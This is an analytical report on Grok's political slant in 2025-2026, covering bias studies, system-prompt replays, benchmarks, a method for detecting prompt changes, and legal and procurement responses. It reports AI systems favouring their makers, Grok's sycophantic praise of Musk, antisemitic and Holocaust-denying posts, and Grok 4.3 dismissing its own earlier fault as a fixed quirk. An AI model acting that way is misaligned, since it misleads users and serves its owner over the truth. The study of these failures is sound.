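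In a larger test, Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts, and had other models score how favourable the answers were. They then estimated how much more favourably each company's models discussed its own controversies than other companies', after allowing for differences between models and between stories. On this measure, 0 means no partiality, and 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the model's own company and entirely unfavourable ones about the others.

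| Company | Partiality towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | No evidence of partiality |

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise balance, but their models still favoured the companies that made them. xAI's score was about three times Anthropic's and four times OpenAI's. Finke and Casper could not tell whether any of the companies had intended this. They reached the models through an API, so the consumer prompts were probably not involved, and the result is weak evidence about whether the July instruction works in the Grok assistant. At each of the four companies with an effect, the newest of the three models they tested was the least partial. Newer models may have become less partial, or they may be better at recognising a test.

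One of Finke and Casper's examples concerns this episode. They gave Grok 4.3 a blog post about Grok's searches for Musk's views and asked whether the user should change how they dealt with xAI. The model answered "No changes needed" and called the behaviour "a transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had detected and fixed, although outside users had publicised it days before xAI's statement. Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was unusually favourable, so it is not typical of Grok 4.3.

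The reply therefore refutes the claim that reticence makes a chatbot neutral, but it does not show that reticence makes no difference. A maker's values can affect which facts any chatbot selects. If the chatbot also gives verdicts, its maker has a second, more direct way to influence people, and a user who demands a one-word answer gets only the verdict.

Musk's opinions are at least public, so users could take them into account if Grok labelled its verdicts as his. Grok came close to doing this in its answer on immigration, but not in its one-word answer on Israel.

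### The praise of Musk in November 2025

In November 2025, the @grok bot began to praise Musk extravagantly. It called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* adds that the bot rated him funnier than Jerry Seinfeld and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. MobileSyrup (2025) reported that the bot named Musk when a journalist asked for the "single greatest person in history".

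Some of these claims are false. Whether Musk is fitter than a professional athlete is an empirical question, and a truth-seeking chatbot should be able to answer it correctly. Others involve values. For example, the Daily Dot reported that when a user made Grok choose between wiping out Slovakia and disabling Musk's brain, it chose to wipe out Slovakia.

Musk wrote on Thursday, 20 November, that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying "absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request to get answers that the model's developer doesn't want. This probably explains some of the posts. Once people discovered that Grok would rank Musk above anyone, they competed to find the most ridiculous comparison, and those who asked about resurrection weren't looking for information.

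Leading questions do not explain the whole episode. The Daily Beast pointed out that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise Musk without being led to. Newswav's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human* reports that Washington Post reporters also got Grok to name him the world's top human. Even where the questions were leading, they would work only on a model that tends to go along with them. Repeating the comparisons with another billionaire's name in place of Musk's would help identify the fault. Equal praise for both men would point to general flattery, while praise for Musk alone would point to bias toward Grok's owner.

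The episode is a suggestive but imperfect test of the July instruction. xAI had written that instruction for Grok 4, but these replies came from the public bot, which has its own prompt. xAI had also released a new model, Grok 4.1, that same week. And the instruction barely covered this case. It barred Grok from relying on Musk's stated beliefs, but Musk had not claimed to be fitter than LeBron James, so a model could follow it exactly and still favour him.

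Still, Grok had told users in January that Musk was not a good person, and ten months later it was ranking him above everyone in history. Nothing Musk did in between could justify that change. xAI apparently deleted many of the posts. After Musk's explanation, another user asked how he compared with the rest of humanity, and Grok gave a more restrained answer, placing his intelligence "among the top 10 minds in history".

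## How far the prompt changes moved Grok's political answers in 2025

In early September 2025, the New York Times published an experiment on how xAI's prompts had affected Grok's political answers. xAI had been posting the @grok bot's system prompts since May, so the reporters could send questions through the API with each dated version. The Times tried to vary only the prompt, whereas most other evidence from that summer consists of screenshots.

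### The New York Times experiment

Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs national surveys. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), the questions come from an ideology survey, so the answers can place a respondent to the left or the right. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the Times asked the questions repeatedly, and WUSF (2025) describes the analysis as covering thousands of answers. Asking repeatedly helps to separate the effect of a prompt from chance.

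By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. These figures don't measure the size of each change, so a small softening counts as much as a complete reversal.

The same prompts pushed Grok right on the economy and left on abortion. The instructions may have led it to sound libertarian, since people who distrust authority often oppose both government spending and abortion bans. But this fits the answers on discrimination less well, because libertarians usually dislike rules about whom employers can hire. Alternatively, an instruction to be bolder may move each answer further in the direction the model already leaned. heise online reports that the gap between subject areas grew,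 which fits this second explanation. If it is right, xAI's edits partly made Grok more emphatic rather than more conservative.

### What single edits did

According to heise online, Grok's answers became more conservative from May onwards, except when an update just after the antisemitic posts moved them significantly to the left. xAI reversed that change within days.

That update was presumably the 8 July edit, when xAI deleted the politically-incorrect line and kept most of the surrounding text. If so, the Times compared two prompts that differed by about one sentence and got noticeably different answers to ordinary political questions, which is good evidence that the line affected Grok's survey answers.

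Grok's answers could shift right without the line, though. The Decoder reports that the rightward shift sped up with the prompt xAI introduced on 11 July, four days before it restored the line. That prompt told Grok to act more independently and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media."

A secondary source reports or interprets someone else's findings, as a newspaper does when it covers a study. Checking the study itself is good practice, but the instruction, like the earlier ones, singled out the mainstream media. It is also hard to follow on some subjects. Researchers who count political attacks rely heavily on news reports to find them, so discounting the press also means discounting much of the evidence behind the academic figures.

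The wording was close to an instruction in the May prompt not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Grok's answers under the May prompt were less conservative, so this sentence is unlikely to explain the whole change. Its effect may have depended on the rest of the prompt.

One of The Decoder's examples is a question about the number of genders. On 8 July, Grok answered "potentially infinite". By 11 July, it was calling that idea "subjective fluff" and claiming that science recognises only two. The answer depends largely on whether "gender" means biological sex or a social identity, and people disagree about which meaning to use. Grok adopted one side's definition in the first answer and the other side's in the second, whereas a reticent chatbot would explain the disagreement and say what biology can establish about sex.

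WUSF describes a similar reversal on X. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a long-standing concern of his. Researchers can measure how far birth rates have fallen, but ranking that decline against other threats requires a judgement about what matters most in a civilisation. Musk had reason to object to the first answer because it was a verdict on a value question, but his fix replaced it with another verdict, one he agreed with.

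### Which side has been more violent

Whether the American left or right has been more violent since 2016 is a better test of Musk's case for Grok, because the question is mainly empirical. The Times asked Grok this question under the May and July prompts. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) quotes the public reply from June that led Musk to accuse the bot of repeating "legacy media".

| Version | Grok's answer |
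|---|---|
| Prompt of 16 May, replayed by the Times | It could not answer "without neutral statistics" |
| Public reply on X in June | "data suggests right-wing political violence has been more frequent and deadly" |
| Prompt of 6 July, replayed by the Times | "the left has been associated with more violent incidents" |

Grok's June answer is right that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier. The Decoder notes that multiple studies support this claim. Far-right gunmen killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018, 23 at a Walmart in El Paso in 2019 and 10 at a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022. Left-wing attackers killed far fewer people over the same years, even counting the five police officers murdered in Dallas in July 2016, whose killer not all researchers class as left-wing.

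The claim about frequency is less certain, because it depends on whether one counts the vandalism, arson and street fights during the 2020 protests. Musk replied that the June answer was "objectively false", but its claim about deaths was correct.

The May answer was evasive and left the user without the evidence. No organisation that counts political attacks is neutral by everybody's standard, so a chatbot that requires "neutral statistics" can avoid the question forever. Grok could have given the figures on deaths and explained the dispute over incidents. But the May prompt included instructions to be extremely sceptical and to admit uncertainty, so the model may have been following them rather than avoiding an argument.

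The July answer was plainer but less accurate. One could defend it by defining a violent incident very broadly, and "associated with" is vague enough to cover a riot at which most of the protesters were peaceful. But it was a misleading answer to the question of which side had been more violent, because it left out the side responsible for most of the deaths. It also did not meet the July prompt's condition that politically incorrect claims be "well substantiated".

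This result counts against the idea that removing a chatbot's caution makes its answers follow the evidence. Musk had promised a chatbot that would state facts no matter whom they offended. In this case the well-supported fact offended many conservatives, and the instruction to be politically incorrect did not lead Grok to state it. People mostly use "politically incorrect" for claims that offend the left, so the phrase may have pushed Grok toward a conclusion of that kind. One question is not enough to show how often this happened, and on other subjects, such as crime statistics, the same instruction might have made Grok more accurate.

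### Grok without the consumer prompt

The Times also put the 41 questions to the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which runs without the public bot's instructions. The Decoder reports that this version's answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

The version of Grok without the prompt served as the experiment's control. If training alone had produced the conservative answers, this version should have given them too. It largely did not, so the prompts probably caused most of the difference.

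The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices aimed at the audience on X. xAI did choose the wording of the prompts. But a third of the answers moved left, which suggests that xAI had only rough control over the result or was not aiming for conservative answers on every subject.

"Neutral" is also relative here, because tests usually place ChatGPT and Gemini somewhat left of centre, and a Grok that resembled them may have leaned left too. The comparison with the control measures what the prompts added to the model's starting point, but not whether that starting point was fair or how training affected both versions.

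A researcher who sends an API request without a system prompt cannot assume that the model receives none. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company puts a fixed text about its safety policy before every API request to that model and filters the input for abuse. However, Grok 4 Fast came out after the Times had published its analysis, and a safety reminder would probably have little effect on a question about taxes.

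### What replaying old prompts leaves out

Running a series of old prompts on the same model is a good way to measure the prompts' effects, but a less reliable way to reconstruct what people saw on X. xAI may have adjusted the bot's model between May and July, and a later model can respond to an old instruction differently from the model xAI wrote it for. Running the prompts through the API also leaves out the thread the bot was replying in and the posts its software retrieved that day.

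The violence question shows that these omissions can matter. Grok declined to answer it under the replayed May prompt, but the public bot gave a user on X a direct answer in June, apparently before xAI made the July changes. The public bot may have found the figures through a search or used a different model, or Grok may have given different answers on different tries.

The replay also depends on xAI having published the whole prompt. Willison found that it had not done so for 8 July, so anyone who replayed that day's published prompt would be testing different instructions from those the bot received.

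### Why other tests gave different results

Other measurements from 2025 gave quite different results for Grok. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language models, ran one in July after news reports that Grok had moved right. For *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, Promptfoo had the models take positions on a seven-point scale and score each other's responses. Grok was to the right of most rivals but left of centre. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was furthest left, and Grok and Claude Opus 4 were closest to neutral.

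Promptfoo also found that Grok was the model most likely to take extreme positions. It could still score near neutral because strong left-wing and right-wing answers can average out. A model that strongly supports both a wealth tax and a border wall could score about the same as one that gives mild answers to both questions, although users would find the two very different.

Grok was harsher on Musk's companies than any other model in the test. Finke and Casper's 2026 comparison found that xAI's models were the most partial to their maker, but it tested later models on news stories about xAI in particular, so the two results do not contradict each other.

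Americans who read the models' answers without knowing their source ranked Grok very differently. The political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed people the responses in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, according to Stanford's business school, people saw nearly every model's response as left-leaning.

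In that May 2025 release, people saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the most neutral. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that users had judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer.

That result is hard to reconcile with a summer of conservative edits unless the study tested something other than the bot on X. Researchers who compare dozens of models usually collect the answers through APIs. If Hall and his colleagues did so without adding xAI's prompts, people were judging the version of Grok that the Times had found similar to ChatGPT and Gemini. That would explain why people judged Grok to be left-leaning, but not why it ranked furthest left. It may have ranked there because it stated its conclusions more bluntly than the other models.

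An answer can also seem slanted without being wrong. Someone who believes that fraud decided the 2020 election may see a correct answer as biased towards Democrats. But perceptions of bias still matter to developers who want people across the political spectrum to trust their chatbots. The study found that a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived left-leaning bias, particularly among Republicans, and made users more satisfied. xAI's May prompt had included such an instruction.

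### Anthropic's even-handedness test

In November 2025, Anthropic measured whether chatbots help both political sides equally well (*Measuring political bias in Claude*). It sent each model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one favouring Democratic healthcare policy and one favouring Republican healthcare policy. A model lost marks if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Grok 4 scored 96%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the differences among the top four too small to matter.

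Grok acknowledged opposing views in 34% of its responses, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5 and 46% for Opus 4.1. It refused almost no requests, while the two Claude models refused 3% and 5%.

On this test, a chatbot permitted to be politically incorrect looked much like one whose developer asks for reticence. One reason is that only one of the test's nine kinds of task is a request for the chatbot's opinion. A model can write equally persuasive essays for and against gun control and still tell a user who asks that gun control is a bad idea.

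Anthropic also tested Grok 4 with the published prompt written for that model, whereas the Times replayed the public bot's prompts. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reproduces the Grok 4 prompt in full. By late July, that prompt contained both the line about politically incorrect claims and the rule about seeking a "non-partisan viewpoint", which could have made Grok more even-handed.

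Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, so the scores may have favoured Anthropic's own models. It gave Grok and Gemini slightly higher scores than Claude, so any favouritism was not strong enough to put Claude first. GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness judgements 92% of the time, whereas human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. However, two models can make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also describes a systematic disagreement. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

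| Measurement | What Grok had to do | What counted as slant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Times | Answer survey questions under dated prompts | Movement left or right as the prompt changed | By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved right and about a third left |
| Promptfoo | Take positions on a seven-point scale | Distance from the centre | Left of centre, but right of most rivals |
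| Free Systems | Answer contentious questions in its own words | The judgement of American readers | The most left-wing of the major models |
| Anthropic | Carry out matched requests from opposing sides | Unequal help, as judged by Claude | 96% even-handed |

All four results could be correct. The prompts may have moved Grok right from a starting point left of centre, and Grok could have remained willing to argue either side on request. The Times experiment is the most useful for judging xAI's edits because it is the only one that compared Grok with itself. The others are better for comparing Grok with its rivals, though their results may not describe the bot on X.

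### Detecting a change from outside

The Times needed xAI's published prompts. Kröger and Barkett tested a method that works without them, by checking whether a chatbot's answers on sensitive subjects have changed. They borrowed the statistics from a tool called Prompt Detective, which other researchers had built to find out whether someone had copied a company's system prompt. The procedure has five steps:

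1. The auditor writes a few open-ended questions on the subject. For Grok there were five, including whether schools should emphasise national pride or past injustices.
2. The auditor asks each question many times on one date, then does the same on a later date.
3. A separate program turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
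4. The auditor averages the embeddings from each date and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages. This is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge.
5. For each question, a program mixes the answers from both dates, splits them at random into two new groups and calculates the similarity again. It repeats this many times.

If nothing has changed, the date of an answer shouldn't matter, and the real similarity should be typical of those from the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits with a similarity at or below the real one. Kröger and Barkett reported a change when the p-value was below 0.05.

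They simulated the two dates by giving a model two different prompts. With short made-up prompts, the method was right in 95% to 100% of cases on two OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet 4. Some of these prompts told the model to let a religious outlook or a conspiracy theory influence its answers. Some of the resulting slants would be hard for a reader to notice. In one example, a prompt told a model to reflect conservative Christian values without mentioning its faith. Asked about abortion, the model wrote warmly about supporting mothers and unborn children but left out the conflict with a woman's control over her body, which the neutral version had mentioned.

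The Grok 4 test used xAI's published prompt as the baseline and one altered version that favoured "Judeo-Christian ethics", limited government and "biblical values". In 50 trials, the method detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarm in the 13 trials where the prompt had stayed the same. The result is encouraging, but all 37 detections concerned the same heavy-handed edit, whereas xAI's edit of 8 July removed about one sentence. A harder and more relevant test would be to run the method on the prompts xAI used that month.

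The method is also sensitive to changes that don't matter. Kröger and Barkett note that even typing errors in a prompt can trigger a positive result. A positive result shows that the answers have changed, but not whether they moved left or right or became less accurate. An auditor would still have to read the answers or add questions like NORC's.

Comparing Grok's later answers with a baseline also can't show whether the original answers were fair. Kröger and Barkett's "neutral" Grok prompt included the line about politically incorrect claims and the instruction to assume that subjective views in the media are biased. An auditor who used that version as the baseline would treat any slant it produced as normal, and would get an alert if xAI removed that slant.

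Regular monitoring would also produce false alarms. Testing an unchanged chatbot daily at a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce about 18 false alarms a year, though a stricter threshold would reduce that number. The public bot would be harder to monitor than a model without search, because the posts it retrieves change with the news. Its answers about immigration could shift overnight after a court ruling, even if xAI had not changed the prompt.

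## How governments and public buyers responded

On 9 July 2025, the day after the @grok bot's worst posts, a court in Ankara restricted access to Grok and Poland asked the European Commission to investigate. Less than a week later, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

### Turkey's blocking orders

The Turkish case concerned the bot's insults to President Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk. AP's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* reports that Ankara's public prosecutor asked for restrictions under the country's internet law, citing a threat to public order, and that a criminal court agreed. The law, No. 5651, allows courts to block online content before anyone has been convicted of a crime.

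Turkey blocked only some of Grok's content, though early headlines called this a ban on Grok. The authorities had identified about 50 posts, according to The Star's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The transport minister said Turkey had not yet imposed a total ban but would if necessary.

The prosecutor also opened a criminal investigation over alleged insults to Erdoğan, Atatürk and Islamic values. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe* describes it as Turkey's first legal action against an AI chatbot. Insulting the president carries up to four years in prison, and Turkish prosecutors have used that offence against journalists and opposition politicians as well as people who post abuse. Political reticence would therefore only partly protect a developer in Turkey. A chatbot that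 offered no opinion of Erdoğan but accurately described corruption allegations against his circle might still get its developer into trouble. That risk gives the developer a reason to make the chatbot evasive.

In September 2025, a Turkish court ordered a block on the whole @grok account. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* says the order relied on the same law's Article 8/A, which covers national security and public order. At the time of that report, the court had not been publicly identified and X had not enforced the order. It is unclear whether X ever did, or whether the criminal investigation led to charges.

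### Poland's request and the Digital Services Act

Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen on 9 July. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* quotes his request for an investigation into "an alleged breach of the DSA" (the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms) and for measures to prevent further abuses of fundamental rights. Gawkowski blamed Musk for loosening Grok's restrictions and warned that Poland could ban X, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*.

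The DSA does not prohibit a chatbot from having political opinions. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service. Those risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections and public debate. The Commission could therefore ask whether X considered the possible effects of giving a bot new political instructions and letting it reply to millions of people, but it could not fine X merely because Grok favours lower taxes. A company that breaks the act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

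Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments* (2025) reported that the Commission confirmed, the day after the letter, that it had received it and was in contact with X. The Commission did not open a formal investigation until 26 January 2026, after a separate scandal over sexualised images. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok's functions in the EU, including the risk of spreading illegal content.

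That wording is broad enough to include antisemitic incitement, which EU law requires member states to treat as a crime. Gawkowski said the Commission had acted at Poland's request, but PAP quotes him on the images, not the July posts. The timing also suggests that the images were the main reason. Over six months, the hate speech had led to a letter and some discussions with X, so the posts alone probably would not have led to a formal case.

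In late November 2026, Libnanews' *Grok : la Virginie et l'Oregon poursuivent SpaceX* mentioned the Commission's investigation without reporting any outcome. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid verification badges, advertising records and restrictions on researchers' access to data, none of which concerned Grok's politics.

### France and the denial of the Holocaust

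The French case is the most serious of the three for Musk personally, although it did not begin with Grok. According to the Paris prosecutor's office (2025), it began with two complaints in January 2025, from a member of parliament and a senior public official, alleging that X's algorithm had been used for foreign interference.

Grok's denial of the Holocaust became part of the case that November. The bot wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed "for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" rather than for mass executions. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the post appeared on a Monday, was still visible on Wednesday evening and had a million views. *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), a statement by the French human rights groups LDH and SOS Racisme announcing a criminal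 complaint, quotes more of the post, in which Grok also argued that the cyanide residues in the chambers were too small for mass killing.

The post presented a false empirical claim as forbidden knowledge. Holocaust deniers have long made this argument, and it has a known rebuttal. Cyanide kills people at much lower concentrations, and much faster, than it kills lice, so rooms used for murder would absorb less of it than rooms used for delousing clothes.

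In follow-up posts, Grok wrote that the original was wrong and had been deleted, and cited evidence that the Nazis had murdered more than a million people at Auschwitz. AP found that Grok's answers about the camp appeared accurate by that Friday. X did not explain what had gone wrong.

Denying the crimes against humanity judged by the Nuremberg tribunal has been a crime in France since 1990. Prosecutors can't try a chatbot, so they need to connect Grok's post to a person or a company. *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (Davies, 2026) describes the allegation as complicity in Grok's denial. The defence could argue that nobody at xAI chose the post's wording or wanted it published. Prosecutors could answer that the company knew Grok had earlier produced posts questioning the Holocaust death toll and praising Hitler, and still left this one up for at least two days. Those warnings make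 the failure look more careless, but carelessness may not be enough, because complicity usually requires that the accused knowingly helped.

The case has advanced several steps since then:

- On 3 February 2026, French police searched X's Paris offices. A statement from the Paris prosecutor, Beccuau (2026), listed Holocaust denial among the suspected offences, alongside offences involving data and sexual images.
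- On 20 April, Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, did not attend the voluntary interviews to which prosecutors had summoned them.
- On 6 May, the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge.

Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) adds that the prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and the companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. Under French law, being placed under formal investigation means that a judge has found serious or consistent evidence against a suspect. It is not a conviction, and the case may still end without a trial. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation.

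Musk had apparently not been placed under formal investigation by late August, when Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* that the deputy prosecutor in charge of the cybercrime section was calling for it in a forthcoming book. Musk has called the investigation politically motivated. Arguing for this step in a book while the judges are considering it makes his accusation easier to believe, though it has no bearing on whether the Auschwitz post was illegal.

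None of these proceedings is known to have produced a fine or conviction over Grok's political or hateful speech, but xAI has paid legal fees, spent management time on them and faced the risk of later penalties. The proceedings concern insults, incitement and Holocaust denial rather than ordinary partisan opinions. No government is known to have acted because Grok said that electing more Democrats would be detrimental. The foreign cases are therefore poor evidence of the consequences a developer would face for letting a polite, accurate chatbot give its opinion on abortion.

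### Federal contracts in the United States

The American government was a potential customer as well as a regulator, and its agencies reacted in different ways.

| Date | Agency | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government | Reportedly dropped a planned agreement to give federal staff access to Grok, after the antisemitic posts |
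| July 2025 | Department of Defense | Announced a contract worth up to $200 million |
| September 2025 | GSA | Agreed to make Grok available to federal agencies until March 2027, for a token 42 cents |
| January 2026 | Department of Defense | Announced that Grok would join its classified and unclassified networks |
| By September 2026 | Department of Defense | Offered staff a customised Grok on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, alongside ChatGPT |

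The cancelled GSA agreement is the clearest commercial loss from the July posts. The reason for the cancellation is less certain than its timing, because it comes from press reports that relied on people inside the agency. The posts may have delayed xAI in that market by less than two months, since the GSA announced similar low-price agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025 and with xAI in late September. Wired reported that the White House had pressed the GSA to bring Grok back.

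The defence department gave contracts with the same $200 million ceiling to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, two of which explicitly ask their chatbots for political balance. A company therefore did not need an outspoken chatbot to qualify, and there is little reason to treat xAI's contract as a reward for Grok's politics. The ceiling is the most that the department could spend under the contract, not a payment to xAI. The announcement shows that the posts were not serious enough to stop the deal, but officials had probably been negotiating for months, so it doesn't show that they had looked at the posts and decided that they didn't matter.

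Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth connected military AI to the dispute over "woke" chatbots more directly. In a speech at SpaceX on 12 January 2026, he announced that Grok would join the department's networks and said that the department's AI "will not be woke". Musk had used the word to mean that a chatbot suppresses true answers for political reasons. Hegseth also wanted systems free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". A model that refuses to help plan an air strike is following a restriction on its use, which is a separate matter from whether it volunteers opinions about immigration.

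Political reticence and limits on military use are separate kinds of restraint, and a developer can adopt either without the other. A chatbot that is completely reticent about politics could still help select targets. According to court filings from June 2026, the US military used a government version of Grok within Maven, its targeting and intelligence system, during operations against Iran. That work doesn't require a model to be politically incorrect. Hegseth's speech suggests that Grok's reputation helped xAI with this administration, but price, technical performance and Musk's existing business with the Pentagon could all have mattered more.

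### The federal rules on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, fifteen days after the posts, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers large language models that federal agencies buy and sets two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
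- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not distort its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Taken literally, these principles are close to political reticence without evasion, and OpenAI and Anthropic could accept most of the wording. The order's examples are less even-handed, since they all concern left-leaning distortions, such as the Google image generator that changed the race of historical figures. An official guided by the examples might look hard for left-leaning bias and miss right-leaning bias, although the principles apply to both.

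Several of Grok's public answers would have failed the order's truthfulness requirement. The Auschwitz post was clearly untruthful, and the answer about political violence under the July 2025 prompt was misleading. The neutrality principle is harder to apply because it covers judgements that a developer encodes intentionally. xAI said it had restored the instructions behind the July posts by accident. Its instruction to assume that the media are biased was deliberate, but the company published it, and the order lets vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt. This exception is sensible for an agency whose staff read the prompt before choosing a model, but it does little for employees who use Grok at work and don't know that the prompt is on GitHub.

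The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued its guidance in December 2025. It told agencies to write the principles into contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. At a minimum, vendors must supply:

- an acceptable use policy;
- documents describing the model and its limits;
- guidance for users;
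- a way to report answers that break the principles.

Agencies can ask for more, including information about system prompts and tests for bias. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

This system depends mainly on paperwork from the seller and complaints from users. It avoids the danger of officials deciding the correct answer to every political question and punishing companies that disagree, but a slanted model can pass if its documents look complete. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, which presumably include the classified networks where the military uses Grok.

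In August 2025, the advocacy group Public Citizen and its allies asked OMB to bar Grok from federal use, arguing that its record was incompatible with the order. Agencies kept buying it. That could be defensible, because a government version has different instructions from the public @grok bot and no hostile thread to imitate. The New York Times had also found that Grok gave much more neutral answers without the public bot's prompt. However, an agency would have to test the version it was buying to know whether that version was also more neutral.

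No federal agency appears to have published a test of Grok against the two principles. The closest public measurement is Anthropic's even-handedness test, on which Grok 4 did well. But Anthropic competes with xAI, and its test used xAI's published consumer prompt, so the result does not show how the customised version on GenAI.mil answers political questions.

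## Grok's political answers in 2026

In February 2026, xAI began rolling out a test version of a new model, Grok 4.20. Musk wrote on X that it was "BASED" and "the only AI that doesn't equivocate" when asked whether America is on stolen land. He and other users posted screenshots of Grok's one-word answers beside its rivals' answers to the same questions. Fox News described several of these posts and quoted an xAI spokesperson who called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence".

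### One-word answers

One of the other questions concerned the attack on Iran that the United States and Israel had just carried out.

| Question | Grok 4.20 | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is America on stolen land? | No | Yes, as the "short answer" | Yes, eventually | The answer is complex |
| Was Trump right to authorise the strike on Iran? | Yes | No | Too nuanced for yes or no | Too nuanced for yes or no |

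Musk's description does not match his own screenshots. ChatGPT and Claude both answered the question about stolen land, and ChatGPT was as direct as Grok about Iran. Grok differed mainly in the answers it gave. In a third example, Grok answered "No" when asked whether Trump is racist. Most of Trump's supporters would like all three answers, but the people who posted them chose the questions, so the examples don't show how Grok would answer a wider set.

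Musk's broader complaint was that a chatbot equivocates if it won't answer in one word, but declining to do so is evasive only if the evidence supports a one-word answer.

Historical evidence can answer part of the question of whether America is on stolen land. The United States bought some land from Native American tribes, took some by war and got much of the rest through treaties that it forced on tribes or later broke. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the government had taken despite a treaty. A chatbot that hid this history would be evasive. But the answer for America as a whole also depends on whether conquest counts as theft and whether a wrong done in the 1870s still affects who should own the land now. Two sentences of history would tell the user more than a bare "Yes" or "No", which would leave out either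 the land that tribes sold willingly or the Black Hills.

The question about Iran depends even more on values. When people posted the screenshots, nobody could know the attack's long-term effects. Even someone who knew them would have to decide how many deaths a given reduction in the threat from Iran was worth. Claude and Gemini were therefore not withholding an answer that the evidence supported. Stopping at "too nuanced" would still have been evasive, because they could have told the user what the strikes hit, what the government said they were for and why critics thought they were illegal.

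Musk's complaint does apply to settled factual questions, because a chatbot that habitually calls political questions nuanced will probably call some settled questions nuanced too.

One could also argue that a user who asks for a one-word answer should get one. OpenAI's objectivity rule is a default that users can override, so even a developer that prefers balance might allow this. But the user then gets the model's leaning without any reasons to check.

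xAI's own instructions were on the side of the longer answer. Since July 2025, Grok's published prompt had allowed the model to ignore a user's demand for a particular format on subjective political questions. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, quote that line from what was still the latest published prompt in March 2026. Grok 4.20 may have had different instructions by then. Or the line may have had little effect, since it said only that the model "may" ignore such demands.

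### The state of the published prompts

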